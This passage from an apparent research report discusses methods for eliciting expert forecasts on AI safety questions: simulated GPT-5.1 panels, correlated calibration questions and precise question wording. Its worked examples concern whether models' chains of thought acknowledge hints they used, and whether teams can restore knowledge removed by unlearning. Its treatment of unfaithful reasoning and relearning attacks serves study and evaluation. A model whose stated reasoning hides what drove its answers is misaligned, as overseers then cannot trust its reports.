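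Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware study. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points on average, while the GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of Group A. The panel can therefore reproduce one group's judgement, but nobody knows which group was right.

The rerun of the ransomware study revealed that one question was ambiguous. Respondents read that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among them is $550,000, then had to estimate how AI would change the amount. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, far below the human answers. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they meant the amount paid by victims who pay, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. Rerunning a question costs little with language models, so they are useful for testing a questionnaire before people spend weeks on it.

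### Interviews and committees

Some prominent reports consult experts without combining their answers into a number. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, as well as a literature review and the team's own analysis. The report lists the experts' unresolved disagreements instead of averaging them. It also rates how likely various problems are, with "likely" meaning a chance of 55% to 75%, but Taylor explains that these ratings are the team's judgements, not the experts'. The experts did not necessarily endorse the report's recommendations either.

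The *International AI Safety Report* reaches its conclusions through drafting and review. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and an advisory panel with members from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations oversaw the first edition. The UK government, which commissioned that edition, says the report included different views and highlighted where experts agreed, disagreed or were uncertain.

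This approach can preserve a minority's reasons, which an average would hide. But readers cannot tell from a phrase such as "experts disagree" whether the split was even or only one person objected, and another team could not repeat the process to check the result. Structured elicitation is easier to check if the organisers publish the individual estimates, as Murray and colleagues did for the malware workshop.

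### When a panel counts one study many times

Suppose nine experts estimate how often models acknowledge hints, and all of them have read Chen and colleagues' results of 25% and 39%. If those results were too low because the judge was unusually strict, all nine estimates will probably be too low as well. The experts' agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, as is agreement among studies that share a judge.

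The way an analyst combines experts' answers can overstate their precision. If nine experts give identical distributions, averaging them produces the same distribution. If the analyst instead treats the nine best guesses as independent measurements, the combined distribution will be a third as wide.

A facilitator can test for this by asking each expert to name the studies behind an estimate and answer again as if the most cited study had never appeared. If the panel's average moves from 35% to 60%, it depended heavily on that study. Language models make the same check easy to run. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a panel on melting ice sheets and added observations from after 2018 to the briefing, GPT-5.1's median estimates of sea-level rise fell by 11% to 28%.

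Reporting what most experts think brings back the problems of vote counting. In the malware workshop, three of the five final answers to the fourth exercise were above 50%, so a reporter could write that most experts expect the criminals to succeed, even though the average was 48%. All three answers above 50% came from Group A, so the majority reflects how many people in each group were still answering by that stage.

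Averages can mislead too, especially for quantities with no upper limit. If four experts expect 100 attackers and a fifth expects 10,000, the mean is 2,080 and the median is 100. Cooke (2026) found in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that the errors in experts' single-number forecasts include many extreme values. In such cases, adding more experts may not stabilize the average. A panel should therefore ask experts for ranges and publish their individual answers.

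The estimates also depend on who is on the panel. The organisers of the malware workshop invited 20 people, and nine attended. Two left halfway through and the organisers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left five for the harder exercises. One of the named participants was also an author of the study. The ransomware team approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. People who accept may be unusually worried about AI, unusually sceptical of that worry or just less busy, and readers cannot tell which from the published estimates. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking everyone who declines for a single quick estimate and comparing the two groups.

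### Replication results as calibration questions

Good calibration questions are easy to find in some fields. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used Cooke's model to forecast food prices, and its facilitator based the calibration questions on past price changes. Such questions are harder to find in AI safety because the field has a much shorter history and its experts have already read most of the published results.

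One proposal is to use unpublished replications. A team would repeat some hint tests and relearning tests, keep the results secret, and ask the experts to predict them. The questions would come from the experts' own field. Nobody could look up the answers, and language models could not have seen them in training. The questions would also be cheap to produce, given how little Young paid for labelling.

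The main difficulty is that the results would not be independent. Suppose Young's 12 acknowledgement rates had been calibration questions. An expert who relied on Chen and colleagues' earlier results might have given values of 15%, 35% and 60% for every model. Nine of the 12 rates were above 60%, so this expert's calibration score would have been less than one in a billion. The nine misses would have come mostly from one wrong assumption about how the test would turn out, but the score would have counted them as separate failures.

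Calleo found the same problem in three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and oil, where many calibration questions were about the same kind of quantity in different regions and years. In the main analysis, the studies' 18 to 21 questions provided as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the errors on any two questions have an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

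An analyst can correct for this by dividing T by the ratio of actual to effective questions. If the ten questions in the three-expert example amounted to only five effective ones, C's calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.057, just enough to pass the cut-off. B would then overtake A and receive 55% of the weight. The corrected scores are fairer to the experts, but in Calleo's simulations they did not make the panel's predictions more accurate. It would be better to vary the questions by using several judge models, model families and types of test.

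Keeping the replication results secret from the experts could also be difficult in a small field, where some of them may have run the replications or heard about them from colleagues. A team might also choose its most surprising results, which would make every expert look badly calibrated. To prevent this, it should publish the list of planned replications in advance and use all of them, whatever the results.

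Even a perfect set of replications would test only one kind of skill. Someone who predicts well how a 7-billion-parameter model will respond to a standard relearning test may have no special insight into the strongest attack anyone will find on a frontier model in three years. The proposal is worth trying for near-term forecasts of similar experiments, but good scores on replications would be weak grounds for giving an expert more weight on long-term and worst-case questions.

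### Drafting questions that experts can answer

Many disagreements on a panel come from the wording of the question. In the malware workshop, the experts asked whether the language model could solve the exercise once or every time, how strong the company's defences were and how long the criminals had. Different experts had assumed different answers.

A vague question about faithfulness would be: "How faithful is the reasoning of current AI models?" One expert might think of Young's Sonnet judge and say 70%, while another thinks of Chen and colleagues and says 30%. Their average of 50% would describe neither test. This version is answerable:

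"In June 2027, an independent team will test the most downloaded open-weight reasoning model released in the previous six months. The team will use Young's 498 questions and six types of hint. It will randomly select 100 cases for each type in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Three trained readers will examine each chain of thought. In what percentage of the 600 cases will at least two of them say that the reasoning presents the hint as a reason for the answer?"

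Each expert would give the lowest plausible percentage, the highest, a best guess and a level of confidence. The question's wording specifies which model counts, how much weight each type of hint gets and whether a passing mention is enough. With 600 independent cases, the standard error would be at most about 2 percentage points, so the result could show clearly which experts were close. It would not show whether the written reasoning caused the answers, which would need a separate question about an intervention.

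For unlearning, a vague question would be: "Will unlearning be robust by 2028?" An expert could say yes because ordinary users will not recover the knowledge, or no because a government could. An answerable version has to name the method, the attackers' budget and the comparison:

"A developer trains two models with 1 billion parameters on the same data, except that only the first model's data includes 5,000 articles about medieval coins. The developer then uses MCU to make the first model unlearn them. Five outside teams each get a copy of that model and 100 hours on one high-end processor to restore the knowledge, without training on the test questions or their answers. The test has 500 unpublished questions, which the models must answer in their own words. What percentage of the first model's original lead over the second will the most successful team restore?"

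The second model must also receive the winning team's training, so that new learning does not count as recovery. Suppose the first model scored 60% before unlearning and the second scored 20%, a lead of 40 points. If the winning team's training brings the unlearned model to 36% and the second model to 24%, the team has restored 12 of the 40 points, or 30%.

This question is about the most successful team because a typical attack is weak evidence about a worst-case claim. An expert who expects four teams to fail and one to restore 80% should answer 80%. The answer applies only to these five teams and this budget, and a sixth team might do better. If the experts' best guesses still ranged from 10% to 90% after the discussion, the developer would learn more by running the experiment than by recruiting more experts.
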